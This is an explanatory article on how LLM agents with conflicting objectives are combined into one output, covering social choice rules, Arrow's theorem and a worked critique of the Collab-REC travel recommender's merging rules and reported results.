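# How LLM agents with competing objectives agree on one output, and whose preferences the result leaves out

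## What it means for agents with different objectives to agree on one output

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers now build systems in which several LLMs work on the same job, sometimes with conflicting goals. A travel service might set one model to find cities that suit the traveller, another to favour famous cities, and a third to steer visitors away from crowded ones. The traveller receives one list, so the service needs a procedure for turning the three sets of proposals into that list. The choice of procedure affects whose preferences the list reflects.

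Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet were already comparing ways to combine voters' rankings in the 1780s. Many of the rules that designers of LLM systems now use come from social choice theory, the field that studies such methods.

An LLM agent is a language model with a role, a goal and a set of permitted actions. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that, at each step, chooses an action based on its goal and the history so far, then receives feedback from its environment. The goal usually comes from a prompt, the text the model reads before it answers, so one model with two different prompts makes two agents.

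An agent's objective is whatever its instructions tell it to promote, which may differ from what the name of its role suggests. *Collab-REC* (Banerjee, Satish and colleagues, 2025) describes a travel recommender with three agents, for personalisation, popularity and sustainability. The sustainability agent is instructed to reduce overtourism while respecting what the user wants. The popularity agent is instructed to match the level of popularity the traveller asks for and, if the traveller expresses no preference, to favour cities of low and medium popularity, so it doesn't push for Paris by default.

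### Why designers split objectives between agents

The simpler design gives one model all the goals in one prompt. Banerjee, Satish and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Agentic Reconciliation*, argue that this design suffers from "objective collapse", in which a single goal dominates the others. In tourism, the dominant goal is usually popularity, because famous cities are so common in the training data. Banerjee and colleagues add in the Collab-REC paper that slightly rewording the prompt can change which goal dominates, and that a trade-off made inside a model is hard to audit.

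Standard training may contribute to this. Developers commonly fit a reward model, which gives each possible response a single score, to people's choices between pairs of responses. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that when those choices come from one user at a time, the score reflects an average user, and it becomes difficult to represent a trade-off between two people who want different things.

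The evidence for objective collapse is weaker than the argument for it. Collab-REC's experiments include a single-agent baseline, but its prompt never lists the three goals. It tells the model to satisfy the traveller's stated preferences and to put them above generic popularity. That comparison cannot show what happens to sustainability when one prompt asks for sustainability, popularity and personal fit together. Banerjee and colleagues also report that single models often recommend busy hubs even when a prompt asks for less-visited places. This is closer to the claim, but it shows a model failing at one request rather than one goal crowding out two others.

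One result suggests a milder problem than collapse. *Fair Agents* (Forster, Müllner and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Yashar Deldjoo in which prompts asking for fairness led a recommender to suggest newer items from a wider range of genres, but made its recommendations significantly less accurate. The added goal changed the output but was difficult to reconcile with the original one.

Splitting the objectives leaves that difficulty in place but moves the trade-off out of the model and into the step that combines the agents' proposals, where people can at least inspect it. Banerjee and colleagues accept that designing this step involves normative choices, and that these may reflect the platform's incentives.

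### Three routes to one output

The most transparent way to reach one output is to compute it with a fixed procedure, called an aggregation rule, that combines ratings or rankings the agents submit. Ordinary code can do this, as in Collab-REC, where a program called the moderator scores and merges the agents' lists over several rounds. The agents can also bargain directly, exchanging offers until they accept one or run out of turns. Or a designer can add a mediator, a language model that reads the parties' positions and writes or proposes a compromise.

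Each route favours one side in its own way. Forster and colleagues warn that when agents decide by discussion, whichever speaks first may have an advantage and the more articulate ones may dominate. A voting rule avoids both problems, and anyone can repeat the calculation, but it uses only the agents' scores or rankings and discards their reasons. Forster and colleagues suggest, as a direction for further work, that a language model acting as mediator may make better use of those reasons.

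### Convergence, compromise and fairness

Whichever route a designer takes, the system ends with one output. Calling that output an agreement leaves three separate questions unanswered.

Agents have converged when their proposals, or the combined output, have stopped changing. This can happen because one agent gave a good reason and the others revised their answers. It can also happen through conformity, where an agent changes its answer to match the others, whatever their reasons. The rules of the exchange may also leave little room for further changes.

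A compromise partly satisfies each objective when no output could fully satisfy them all. Agents can agree on an output without reaching a compromise. *Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes* (2026) argues that two LLM agents with opposed objectives drift into agreement from any starting point and finish in a state that satisfies neither objective. It attributes this to neither agent being able to recognise that their joint course is a bad one. Most compromises also fall short of both objectives, so the fault lies in settling on an output when a better one for both was available.

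A compromise can be unfair, giving one side most of what it sought and the other very little. *Convergence dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned objectives* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and Earle, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which this imbalance can be calculated. Two agents take turns revising a shared estimate, each moving it a little toward its own fixed target. The agents are one-layer transformers, much simpler than a working language model, and their task is a regression problem with the data in their prompts. The estimate settles at a point where neither agent reaches its target, and their remaining errors are generally unequal.

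The split depends on how strongly each agent corrects an error, which depends on the examples in its prompt. In the simplest case, the targets are a distance D apart on a line and the steps are very small. If agent W corrects with strength a and agent U with strength b, the estimate settles at a distance D × a/(a + b) from U's target and D × b/(a + b) from W's. When W corrects three times as strongly as U, the estimate settles three quarters of the way from U's target to W's. Anyone who knows the prompts and the targets can calculate this before the exchange begins. Cosentino and colleagues found matching results with small trained models. Agents discussing cities in English are in a very different setting, but even in this simple case a stable outcome can be uneven.

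Judging whether an output is fair also requires a standard, and the plausible standards conflict. One could maximize total satisfaction, protect the agent that does worst, or give each group of agents influence in proportion to its size. These standards conflict most over minority preferences, which fewer agents hold or which carry less weight than the preferences against them.

### Four cities and five rules

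Suppose three agents rate four European cities from 1 to 10, and the system must recommend one city. The ratings are invented, and the popularity agent in this example favours famous places, unlike the one in Collab-REC.

| City | Popularity agent | Personalisation agent | Sustainability agent | Sum | Lowest rating | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 10 | 9 | 1 | **20** | 1 | 90 |
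| Porto | 7 | 7 | 4 | 18 | 4 | **196** |
| Brno | 5 | 5 | 6 | 16 | **5** | 150 |
| Sibiu | 1 | 2 | 10 | 13 | 1 | 20 |

The additive rule chooses the option with the highest sum of ratings, r₁(x) + r₂(x) + r₃(x), where rᵢ(x) is agent i's rating of city x. Here it chooses Paris, with a total of 20. The sustainability agent's rating of 1 counts toward that total, but the other two agents' ratings of 10 and 9 make up for it.

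Least misery chooses the option whose lowest rating is highest, which here means the city with the largest min{r₁(x), r₂(x), r₃(x)}. It picks Brno, where no rating is below 5, but none is above 6 either. The rule also ties Paris and Sibiu, which both have a lowest rating of 1. A refinement called leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-lowest ratings, then the third-lowest, and so on.

The Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the ratings and chooses the option with the largest result. Porto wins with 7 × 7 × 4 = 196. A very low rating lowers a product more than it lowers a sum, which is why Paris drops to 90. Unlike least misery, the Nash product also counts the higher ratings.

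Plurality and Borda use only each agent's ranking of the cities. Under plurality, each agent votes for its favourite, and Paris beats Sibiu by two votes to one. Under Borda, each agent gives 4 points to its first choice, 3 to its second, 2 to its third and 1 to its last. Paris gets 9 points, Porto 8, Brno 7 and Sibiu 6.

Paris wins under three of the five rules, but that is a poor reason to call it the fair choice, because the popularity and personalisation agents rank the cities identically and any rule that counts votes will treat them as a majority of two against one. Without the popularity agent, the additive rule picks Sibiu, with 12 points against 11 for Porto and Brno and 10 for Paris. In this example, a designer who runs a separate popularity agent is in effect choosing Paris. Least misery picks Brno with or without that agent.

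Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, uses the additive rule and least misery to illustrate a general problem. When the two rules pick different options, the ratings alone cannot determine which option to choose, so someone has to decide how to combine the ratings. Leaving this decision to a language model does not avoid the problem, because current models differ in which rule their recommendations match.

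The highest-sum and highest-minimum rules sometimes select the same option. In a sample table in *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity* (Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile, 2025), one user rates five items 4, 2, 2, 10 and 9, and another rates them 10, 7, 3, 4 and 7. The fifth item has both the highest sum (16) and the highest minimum (7), so both rules select it.

### Ratings need a common scale

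The sums in the table assume that a point from one agent is worth as much as a point from another. The minimums assume that a 4 from the sustainability agent is a worse result than a 5 from the popularity agent. Neither assumption is safe, and the winners depend on them. Suppose the sustainability agent keeps the cities in the same order but uses the scale differently:

| Sustainability agent's ratings (Paris, Porto, Brno, Sibiu) | Additive rule | Least misery | Nash product |
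|---|---|---|---|
| As before: 1, 4, 6, 10 | Paris | Brno | Porto |
| Doubled: 2, 8, 12, 20 | Sibiu | Porto | Porto |
| Raised by 3: 4, 7, 9, 13 | Paris | Porto | Paris |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains the pattern for the additive rule and least misery. The additive rule requires comparable units. If one agent's points are twice as large as everybody else's, its gains and losses count double, but adding 3 to all of its ratings raises every city's total equally and doesn't affect the result. Least misery requires comparable levels, because it has to identify which agent is worst off. Its choice stays the same under any change of scale that keeps the ratings in order, provided that every agent's ratings change in the same way. Such a change can alter the additive rule's choice. Replacing every rating in the original table with its square root makes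 Porto the additive winner (7.29 against 7.16 for Paris), while least misery still selects Brno. Doubling one agent's ratings doesn't affect the Nash product's choice, because it doubles every city's product, but the choice does depend on where each agent's zero lies.

People have long argued about whether one person's satisfaction can be compared with another's, but an LLM agent's rating of 7 is text that a model generated from a prompt, and a designer needs a reason to treat it as equal to another agent's 7. Du handles this in one experiment by giving both users' ratings the same stated meaning on a 0–10 scale. In another, which uses people's film ratings, Du lists the assumption of a shared scale as a limitation.

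A common fix is to rescale each agent's ratings so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1. In the four-city example, this doesn't change any of the three winners. But if an agent rates every city almost the same, rescaling stretches its tiny differences to the full scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related objection about people, that equating everyone's best outcomes treats a modest eater's cheap meal and another person's caviar as equally satisfying.

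### Arrow's theorem

Rankings avoid the problem of scale, but they can't always be combined in a satisfactory way. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with more than two options, no procedure for combining individual rankings into a collective one can meet five conditions at once. The procedure must accept any combination of individual rankings, always produce a ranking (ties allowed), and respect a unanimous preference. It must also have no dictator, meaning a participant whose strict preferences always prevail, and it must order any two options based only on how the participants rank those two.

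Borda violates the last condition. If the sustainability agent moves Porto from third place to first, ahead of Sibiu and Brno, Porto rises to 10 points and overtakes Paris, which stays on 9. This happens even though the sustainability agent still ranks Porto above Paris and the other agents have changed nothing. An agent could submit that ranking insincerely to keep Paris from winning.

Ratings can avoid the impossibility in Arrow's theorem, but only if they are comparable between participants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) notes that if people may have very different thresholds for awarding the same grade, grades carry no more information than rankings, and a closely related impossibility result applies.

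It is less clear that the theorem applies when the participants represent criteria rather than people. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that it does not apply to moral criteria. Her reason was that a person might rank the same options in many ways, but a moral criterion can rank them in only one, so the procedure does not need to handle every possible ranking. LLM agents fall in between, because an agent's objective may be fixed while its ranking can still vary with the wording of its prompt.

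Even when the theorem does not apply to a procedure, a minority may gain nothing. If two of three agents always rank the cities the same way, majority voting between pairs of cities always produces a consistent order, which is the ranking those two agents share.

### Three tests of an outcome

One useful measure is each objective's shortfall, the gap between the result it gets and the best result any available option would give it. Forster and colleagues propose a similar quantity, "fairness regret", which they measure from an agent's perfect score. A perfect score may be out of reach for reasons unrelated to the other agents, so the best attainable result is the better baseline here. Paris leaves the popularity and personalisation agents with no shortfall and the sustainability agent with 9 points. For Porto the three shortfalls are 3, 2 and 6, and for Brno 5, 4 and 4. Paris has the smallest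 total and Brno the smallest maximum, so which city looks best depends on which of these an experiment reports. The earlier worry about scales also applies to subtracting and adding these points.

When the output is a list, we can measure how much of it reflects a lone agent's choices. Suppose the system recommends two cities and chooses both by the additive rule. The list is Paris and Porto, the top two choices of both the popularity agent and the personalisation agent. It includes neither of the sustainability agent's top two, Sibiu and Brno, although that agent is one of three. Proportional rules and turn-taking are meant to prevent this.

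Removing an agent and running the rule again is a stricter check of its influence than counting places, which can mislead because a city may be on the list thanks to another agent's support. For a single recommendation, the additive rule picks Paris with or without the sustainability agent, so the agent has no effect on the winner. Under least misery, including the agent changes the choice from Paris to Brno. Forster and colleagues want designers to quantify each stakeholder's influence on the final ranking, and this check is one simple way to begin.

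The remaining test is whether another output would help the worst-off agent with only a small loss to the others. If the others would lose nothing, the chosen output is wasteful. None of the four cities is wasteful, because the popularity and sustainability agents rank them in opposite orders, so every switch hurts one of the two. Even Sibiu passes, though two agents rate it 1 and 2, so avoiding waste is a very weak requirement. Switching from Paris to Porto raises the sustainability agent's rating from 1 to 4 and lowers the other agents' ratings by 3 and 2 points. Switching from Porto to Brno raises it by 2 more and lowers the others by 2 each. Whether those losses are small is a judgement, and an experimenter needs the agents' ratings of the outputs that the system did not choose in order to make it.

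## How Collab-REC merges three travel agents' lists

Collab-REC's merging step is simple enough to recompute by hand. The system sends a traveller's request to three LLM agents, and each returns a ranked list of ten cities from a catalogue of 200. A moderator checks the lists, scores the cities and puts the ten highest-scoring ones into a collective offer. Each agent then receives that offer with feedback and revises its list, and the cycle runs for at most ten rounds. Banerjee and colleagues revised their preprint in March 2026 and published the system in the journal *ACM Transactions on Recommender Systems* that August.

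In each run, all three agents use the same model. Banerjee and colleagues tried six models, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 down to a four-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma. Sharing a model keeps any one objective from gaining an advantage through a stronger model, but it also gives the three agents the same biases. If the model has learned to suggest Paris, Paris may appear on all three lists regardless of their prompts.

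Banerjee and colleagues used ordinary code for the moderator because a fourth language model would add randomness and might invent cities. Given the same lists and history, the code always produces the same offer, so readers can work out how the rules treat an agent that disagrees with the other two without running any model.

### The requests and the catalogue

The synthetic requests come from *SynthTRIPs* (Banerjee, Satish and colleagues, 2025), which used language models to write them from a short description of a traveller and a set of filters. Preference filters cover budget, month and interests. Sustainability filters cover seasonality (travelling in a less crowded month), walkability and air quality. A popularity filter specifies a low, medium or high tier, based on a city's number of Tripadvisor reviews. In Collab-REC, each agent receives the filters for its objective.

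Some filters are much harder to satisfy than others. About 59 percent of the catalogue's cities are in the high-popularity tier, 30 percent in the medium tier and 11 percent in the low tier. A request for a famous city therefore has over a hundred acceptable answers, while a request for a little-visited one has about 22. Banerjee and colleagues balanced the requests across the tiers, so roughly a third ask for a little-visited city.

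Most requests also have no sustainability filter, so the sustainability agent has to rely on the general instructions in its prompt. A "medium" request has two preference filters and a "hard" one has all three, but only requests in a separate "sustainable" class include a sustainability filter.

### What each role prompt asks for

The personalisation agent has instructions to put the traveller's preferences and filters first, assume nothing beyond them, and state any trade-off it cannot avoid.

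The popularity agent, which favours less-visited cities unless the traveller states another preference, must reason about visitor numbers. Its prompt roughly defines low popularity as up to 150 points of interest in a city, medium as 150 to 400, and high as 400 to 9,000. Since the catalogue's popularity tiers come from review counts, an agent that follows these bands can still propose a city that the moderator counts as a miss.

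The sustainability agent's prompt is mostly about crowds too. Unless the traveller has stated a sustainability preference, the agent should favour "less popular but well-established destinations", less crowded places and off-season travel. In peak season, it should look for alternatives to the major hubs. The role prompt does not mention air quality or walkability, although these are two of the three sustainability filters.

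The popularity and sustainability agents therefore often look for the same places. This happens when the traveller asks for somewhere quiet or expresses no view about popularity, and the personalisation agent is then most likely to be outnumbered. When the traveller asks for a famous city, the popularity agent looks for busy places, and the sustainability agent may be alone. So having three roles does not guarantee three independent views.

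### How the moderator scores a city

Before scoring, the moderator looks up each proposed city. If a city is missing from the catalogue or the system has already rejected it, the moderator asks the agent once for a substitute. In an example from Banerjee and colleagues, the sustainability agent proposed Poznań, which is not in the catalogue, and then proposed Košice after a warning.

The moderator then updates each city's running score:

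score after round t = score after round t − 1 + Σ (1 / rank) × (success + reliability − invalid-output rate)

The sum runs over the agents that listed the city, and "rank" is the city's position on each agent's list. First place counts twice as much as second and ten times as much as tenth. The second bracket is the same for every city on an agent's list, so it works as that agent's weight for the round.

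*Success* is the share of an agent's own filters that its cities match, averaged over its list. Suppose the personalisation agent has three filters, four of its cities match all three, and the other six match two. Its success is (4 × 1 + 6 × 2/3) / 10 = 0.8. The popularity agent has only one filter, so each city scores either 0 or 1. If five of its ten cities are in the right tier, its success is 0.5. On many requests the sustainability agent has no filters, which would make the formula divide by zero, so its success must then depend on a default in the code.

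*Reliability* measures how little an agent's list has changed since the previous round. The moderator adds up the changes in rank, a penalty for each city the agent dropped and a penalty for each city it added. It divides the total by the list length times the sum of the two per-city penalties, and subtracts the result from 1. If an agent replaces n of its ten cities and leaves the others where they were, its reliability is 1 − n/10. Banerjee and colleagues intended a smaller penalty for adding cities from the collective offer, but it makes no difference in this case because the penalty for adding a city also appears in the divisor.

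The *invalid-output rate* is the share of an agent's ten cities that are still invalid after the request for substitutes. Banerjee and colleagues call it the hallucination rate, though it counts real cities that the system has rejected as well as made-up ones. An agent that keeps proposing a rejected favourite therefore receives the same penalty as one that invents a city.

The formula uses each city's position in the agents' lists, so it does not need to compare one agent's ratings with another's. The revision prompt asks each agent to score candidates from 1 to 100, but the moderator uses only the resulting order. The moderator also rescales the final scores to run from 0 to 1, which does not change the order of the cities.

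The weights, however, reintroduce a similar comparison. If the popularity agent has a success of 0.5 and the personalisation agent 0.8, the formula gives the popularity agent less say over every place on the list. That may be fair, since half its proposals missed their target, but its target may also have been harder. An agent looking for low-tier cities has to pick ten from a group of about 22, and in the 2025 version of the experiments its success on such requests was often below 0.3 in the early rounds. The formula reduces an agent's influence in the same way whether it searched badly or had a difficult filter.

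Dividing by rank has a large effect even when the agents have equal weights. In the earlier example, Paris would get 2.25 points, Sibiu 1.5, Porto 1.33 and Brno 1.17. A two-city list would then contain Paris and Sibiu, whereas the additive rule chose Paris and Porto. The sustainability agent would get its favourite, Sibiu, but the list would lose Porto, which came closest to suiting everyone. The formula tends to favour the agents' first choices over cities they can all accept. With equal weights, a city that one agent ranks first and the others omit scores 1, while a city that all three rank fourth scores 0.75.

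### A worked first round

Suppose a traveller wants famous cities. The popularity and personalisation agents submit identical lists of ten, and the sustainability agent submits ten other cities. Every agent starts with a reliability of 1 and an invalid-output rate of 0. Success is 0.9 for the popularity agent, 0.8 for the personalisation agent and 0.5 for the sustainability agent. These inputs are invented. The figures here and in the discussion of rejection below are calculated from the published rules, and Banerjee and colleagues did not report them.

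The three agents' weights are 1.9, 1.8 and 1.5. A city in position k scores (1.9 + 1.8)/k = 3.7/k on the list that two agents share and 1.5/k on the sustainability agent's list.

| Place in the offer | City | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shared list, 1st | 3.70 |
| 2 | Shared list, 2nd | 1.85 |
| 3 | **Sustainability list, 1st** | 1.50 |
| 4 | Shared list, 3rd | 1.23 |
| 5 | Shared list, 4th | 0.93 |
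| 6 | **Sustainability list, 2nd** | 0.75 |
| 7 | Shared list, 5th | 0.74 |
| 8 | Shared list, 6th | 0.62 |
| 9 | Shared list, 7th | 0.53 |
| 10 | **Sustainability list, 3rd** | 0.50 |
| Left out | Shared list, 8th | 0.46 |

The sustainability agent gets three of the ten places, which is almost exactly proportional to its 29 percent of the weight (1.5 of 5.2 units). This is because, when the lists do not overlap, the moderator divides each agent's weight by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and awards places to the largest results. Many countries use the same procedure, called the D'Hondt method, to allocate parliamentary seats to parties.

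The sustainability agent would still get three places with any success from about 0.39 to 1. Even with a perfect success of 1, its fourth city would score 0.50, below the 0.53 of the seventh city on the shared list. If its success fell below about 0.39, it would get two places, but it could not get fewer in this round.

The duplicated list puts the sustainability agent at some disadvantage. If we remove the popularity agent and repeat the calculation, the sustainability agent gets four places and ties for a fifth. But it still does well in the actual opening round for an agent facing two opponents with identical preferences.

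### What the rejection policy can do to those places

The collective offer then goes back to the agents. Each may replace up to three of the ten cities with others from a pool that the moderator supplies. Leaving out an offered city counts as a vote against it. The system strikes a city when at least two agents omit it under *majority rejection*, or when even one does under *aggressive rejection*. Once a city is struck, the agents may never propose it again and the moderator may not select it.

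Banerjee and colleagues illustrate a revision with a request for walkable, little-visited cities with museums and historical sites in September. The first collective offer includes Paris, Vienna and London. The popularity agent replaces Amsterdam, London and Paris, and the sustainability agent replaces Amsterdam, London and Arkhangelsk. Majority rejection would remove Amsterdam and London because both agents dropped them. It would remove Paris or Arkhangelsk only if the personalisation agent had dropped that city too, and Banerjee and colleagues do not name the three cities that agent dropped. Aggressive rejection would remove all four.

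Here the popularity and sustainability agents remove cities that hardly fit the request, as the policy's designers want. The same mechanism can also remove every city that a lone agent put in the offer.

In the worked round, the offer contains the top seven cities from the shared list and the sustainability agent's top three. Suppose the replacement pool contains every city the agents have proposed, each agent keeps to its original order as far as the rules allow, and success stays the same. The popularity and personalisation agents each keep the seven cities from their list and use their three replacements to bring back its eighth, ninth and tenth. Because both agents have now omitted the sustainability agent's three cities, majority rejection permanently removes all three after a single revision.

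The two agents can do this without planning to. Each ranks cities by its own objective, and their votes coincide because their objectives do. The replacement limit doesn't prevent this, because it lets each agent omit exactly as many cities as the sustainability agent has on the shared list. The sustainability agent can omit three cities from that list, but its vote alone doesn't remove any of them.

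The limit also reduces the sustainability agent's weight. Only three of the offered cities are from its original list of ten, the fewest of any agent, so to keep seven it must adopt at least four from the shared list. It must therefore drop at least four of its original cities, and the formula lowers its reliability to 0.6 at most for those changes. The other two agents can restore their original lists in full and keep a reliability of 1.

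The drop in the sustainability agent's reliability keeps its fourth choice, now its highest-ranked remaining city, out of the next offer. That city has 1.5/4 points from the first round and 1.1/4 from the second, or 0.65 in total. The tenth city on the shared list has 3.7/10 from each round, or 0.74, so cities from that list fill all ten places. Had the sustainability agent's reliability stayed at 1, its fourth choice would have scored 0.75 and taken the last place.

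Under aggressive rejection, the popularity and personalisation agents again strike the sustainability agent's top three cities, though either could now do so alone. But the sustainability agent can also strike three cities. If it strikes the top three from the shared list, the next offer contains that list's other seven cities and the sustainability agent's fourth, fifth and sixth choices.

| | Shared list | Sustainability agent's list |
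|---|---|---|
| Opening offer | 1st to 7th | 1st to 3rd |
| Next offer, majority rejection | 1st to 10th | None |
| Next offer, aggressive rejection | 4th to 10th | 4th to 6th |

Aggressive rejection keeps the seven-to-three split, but each agent's places now hold lower choices than they did in the opening offer. The opening offer was better for every agent, judged by its own ranking of the cities it proposed, so the new offer is wasteful in the sense defined earlier. This policy gives a lone agent a real veto, but it also gives one to every agent it disagrees with.

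These are extreme cases. Agents running on the same model will rarely produce lists that are identical or completely different, and a sustainability agent that moved its fourth choice to the top of its revised list could win a place back. The limits on what each policy can remove apply more generally. If every agent obeys the replacement rule, the agents make at most nine omissions in total per round. Aggressive rejection can therefore remove up to nine of the ten offered cities, while majority rejection can remove at most four, because each removal needs two omissions. Over nine revisions, aggressive rejection could remove up to 81 cities and majority rejection up to 36. Since only about 22 cities are in the low tier, either policy could in principle remove all of them.

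Banerjee and colleagues took the idea for the replacement limit from bargaining theory. Erlich, Hazon and Kraus (2018), in *Negotiation Strategies for Agents with Ordinal Preferences*, studied a protocol called Voting by Alternating Offers and Vetoes. Two parties take turns offering one outcome from a finite set, and the other party accepts or rejects it. Nobody may make the same offer twice, and if the parties reject everything else, the last outcome left is the result. With six outcomes, the party that offers first can reject two offers before the last round and the other can reject three, so the first can be sure to avoid its two worst outcomes and the other its three worst. In one of their examples, only one outcome is not among the worst for either party, and rational play leads to it. It is the first party's fourth choice and the other party's second.

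That protection comes from giving each party its own vetoes. Majority rejection gives a lone agent no vetoes. Aggressive rejection gives it up to three per round, but gives every other agent the same number. Erlich and colleagues also show that when both parties know each other's rankings and play rationally, they never settle on an outcome when another would be better for both. Aggressive rejection has no counterpart to this result, because Collab-REC's agents do not know one another's rankings and their prompts do not present the task as bargaining.

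### How much agreement the rules impose

Banerjee and colleagues describe the process as a negotiation, but the agents never exchange messages. The 2026 base prompt describes each one as an independent expert and includes the line "You do NOT know that other agents exist." This isolation is imperfect, because the sustainability agent's prompt mentions "other agent objectives" and the revision prompts refer to a moderator and a collective offer. But an agent that sees Vienna in the offer still cannot learn which agent proposed it or why. It also cannot agree to keep Vienna in return for Sibiu, as agents that bargain directly could.

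In every round after the first, each agent must explain in at most 200 characters which cities it kept, which it replaced and how it responded to the feedback. These explanations don't affect the merged list. The prompt includes a warning that an incomplete explanation will result in a poor "feedback acknowledgment score", but the moderator's formula has no term for that score, and the revision prompt doesn't include the other agents' explanations.

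Much of the agreement between the agents' lists comes from the seven-city rule. If two agents each keep seven of the same ten cities, their lists must share at least 7 + 7 − 10 = 4 cities. All three lists must share at least one. Two random lists of ten from a catalogue of 200 would share 0.5 cities on average. In the worked example, the sustainability agent starts with no cities in common with the other agents, and after one revision it shares at least four with each of them. It could make that revision even if it still considered all of those cities poor choices. Because the agent is obeying an instruction, this convergence is not evidence of persuasion, and it is not quite conformity either. Asking each agent for one more list with the offer removed from its prompt would show how much of the agreement remained.

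The rule is an instruction with a penalty attached, so an agent can break it, and the overlap of four is guaranteed only when both agents comply. In an example from Banerjee and colleagues, the feedback includes a warning that the agent rejected five cities in the previous round. It also includes praise because more than half of the agent's previous recommendations were relevant. The moderator judges relevance here by how many of an agent's cities reached the collective offer, so an agent in the minority will tend to miss that praise even when its cities match its own filters perfectly. Whether the praise changes what a model writes would have to be tested, but any push it gives is toward the offer.

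The running score makes the offer harder to change with each round. In the worked example, after majority rejection, the tenth city on the shared list holds the last place in the offer and gains 0.37 points per round. Suppose the sustainability agent adds a new city at the top of its list, with its full opening weight of 1.5. The new city would win a place in the fourth round, when the tenth city's score is 1.48, but not in the fifth, when that score reaches 1.85. The offer can therefore stop changing because its cities have accumulated points, even if an agent has just found a better one.

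The system decides when to stop by scoring the offer, without asking the agents whether they accept it. The moderator scores the offer against all of the traveller's filters, using the same calculation as for a single agent. The 2025 version ran for at least five rounds and at most ten, and within that range it stopped once the score reached 1 or had risen by a set percentage. The 2026 version uses a "patience" rule, which ends the process once further rounds have stopped improving the score, and keeps ten rounds as the default limit. Both rules use an average over filters, which can hide a complete loss for one objective. On a hard request with three preference filters and one popularity filter, an offer would score 0.75 if every city matched the budget, month and interests but none was in the right popularity tier. The patience rule would end the process there if the score stopped rising.

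## What Collab-REC's results show about compromise, and what they leave unmeasured

Banerjee and colleagues conclude in their position paper that Collab-REC "effectively balances" user preferences, popularity and sustainability. In their experiments, its lists satisfied more of a traveller's filters than a single model's lists did, and usually spread recommendations over more cities. But the published figures are averages, which cannot show whether all three objectives benefited.

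### The experiment

Banerjee and colleagues tested the system on 900 synthetic requests, with no travellers taking part. There were 100 requests for each combination of the three popularity tiers and the medium, hard and sustainable classes of request. Gemini was one of the six models under test, so they used only requests written by another model, Llama 3.2.

Collab-REC uses four baselines. One picks ten cities at random, and another always returns the ten most popular cities, whatever the request. The third prompts a single model for one list. The last uses the three specialist agents, but the moderator merges their lists only once.

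The main measure is the same score that the moderator uses to decide when to stop. For each city in the final list, it takes the share of the request's filters that the city satisfies, and then averages over the list:

score = (1/10) × Σ (filters the city satisfies / filters in the request)

A random list scores 0.501, so about half of the filters are satisfied by luck.

| Model | One agent | One round | Early stop, aggressive | Ten rounds, aggressive | Early stop, majority | Ten rounds, majority |
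|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.465 | 0.594 | 0.657 | 0.620 | 0.647 | 0.632 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.520 | 0.616 | 0.648 | 0.617 | 0.636 | 0.621 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.632 | 0.640 | 0.661 | 0.625 | 0.655 | 0.634 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.616 | 0.618 | 0.647 | 0.617 | 0.637 | 0.621 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.536 | 0.597 | 0.666 | 0.624 | 0.662 | 0.628 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.615 | 0.617 | 0.650 | 0.618 | 0.636 | 0.620 |

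With early stopping, the full system beat the single agent for every model under both rejection policies, aggressive and majority, and the differences were statistically significant. Its advantage over a single round was smaller, and was significant for all six models under aggressive rejection but only for Claude and Olmo under majority rejection. With Claude and aggressive rejection, the early-stopped list beat the one-round list on 59.6 percent of requests, tied on 26.2 percent, and did worse on about 14 percent.

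### Missing cities in the single-agent lists

Claude's single-agent score of 0.465 is lower than a random list's. Poor judgement is unlikely to explain this, since a model that ignored the request completely should still score about 0.5. Banerjee and colleagues report that Claude produced no valid output for about 157 of the 900 requests in this setup, and GPT-OSS for about 17.

The paper's coverage figures suggest that the problem was wider. They include the number of different cities each system recommended and the average number of times each city appeared. Multiplying the two gives the total number of recommendations, which is about 9,000, or ten per request, for every version of Collab-REC but often not for the single agents.

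| Model | Cities per request, one agent | Gain from one agent to early stop, aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 7.3 | 0.192 |
| Gemini | 8.3 | 0.128 |
| GPT-OSS | 9.7 | 0.029 |
| Gemma 12B | 9.9 | 0.031 |
| Olmo | 53.9 | 0.130 |
| Gemma 4B | 9.9 | 0.035 |

The three models with large gains are the three whose single-agent lists were far from ten cities long. Olmo averaged 54 cities per request, more than a quarter of the catalogue, and a list that long can hardly score much above random. Claude and Gemini listed fewer than ten, and the effect on their scores depends on how the experimenters scored the empty slots. If each empty slot counted as failing every filter, the cities Claude did name satisfied about 0.635 of the filters and Gemini's about 0.627, both higher than those models' one-round scores. If the experimenters left the failed responses out of the average, Claude's result needs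 another explanation.

For the other three models, three agents scored 0.002 to 0.008 higher after one round than a single agent, and none of these differences was significant. Splitting the objectives between agents therefore did little to raise the score by itself. Most of the gain of about 0.03 came from the later rounds.

The single agent may also have had less information than the specialists. The specialists' published prompt has a slot for the structured filters, which the single agent's prompt lacks. The single agent's prompt also has no slot for the request, so the published version may be incomplete. But if the single agent saw only the text of the request, it was scored on filters it had to guess. SynthTRIPs used GPT-4o to count how many filters were recognisable in the requests that Llama wrote. On average, 76 percent were recognisable in requests written without a traveller persona,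 64 percent in requests written with one, and 4 percent when the prompt contained both a persona and an example request.

Banerjee and colleagues count repairing broken output in the moderator's favour. This is a real benefit, but it is different from compromise, and a program that checked a single model's list and asked for corrections might provide much of it.

### Whether early stopping has an advantage

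The process ends immediately if every listed city satisfies every filter. Otherwise it runs for at least three rounds and stops when neither of the last two offers has improved on the one before them by at least 0.005. On average, it stopped after 3.7 to 4.0 rounds.

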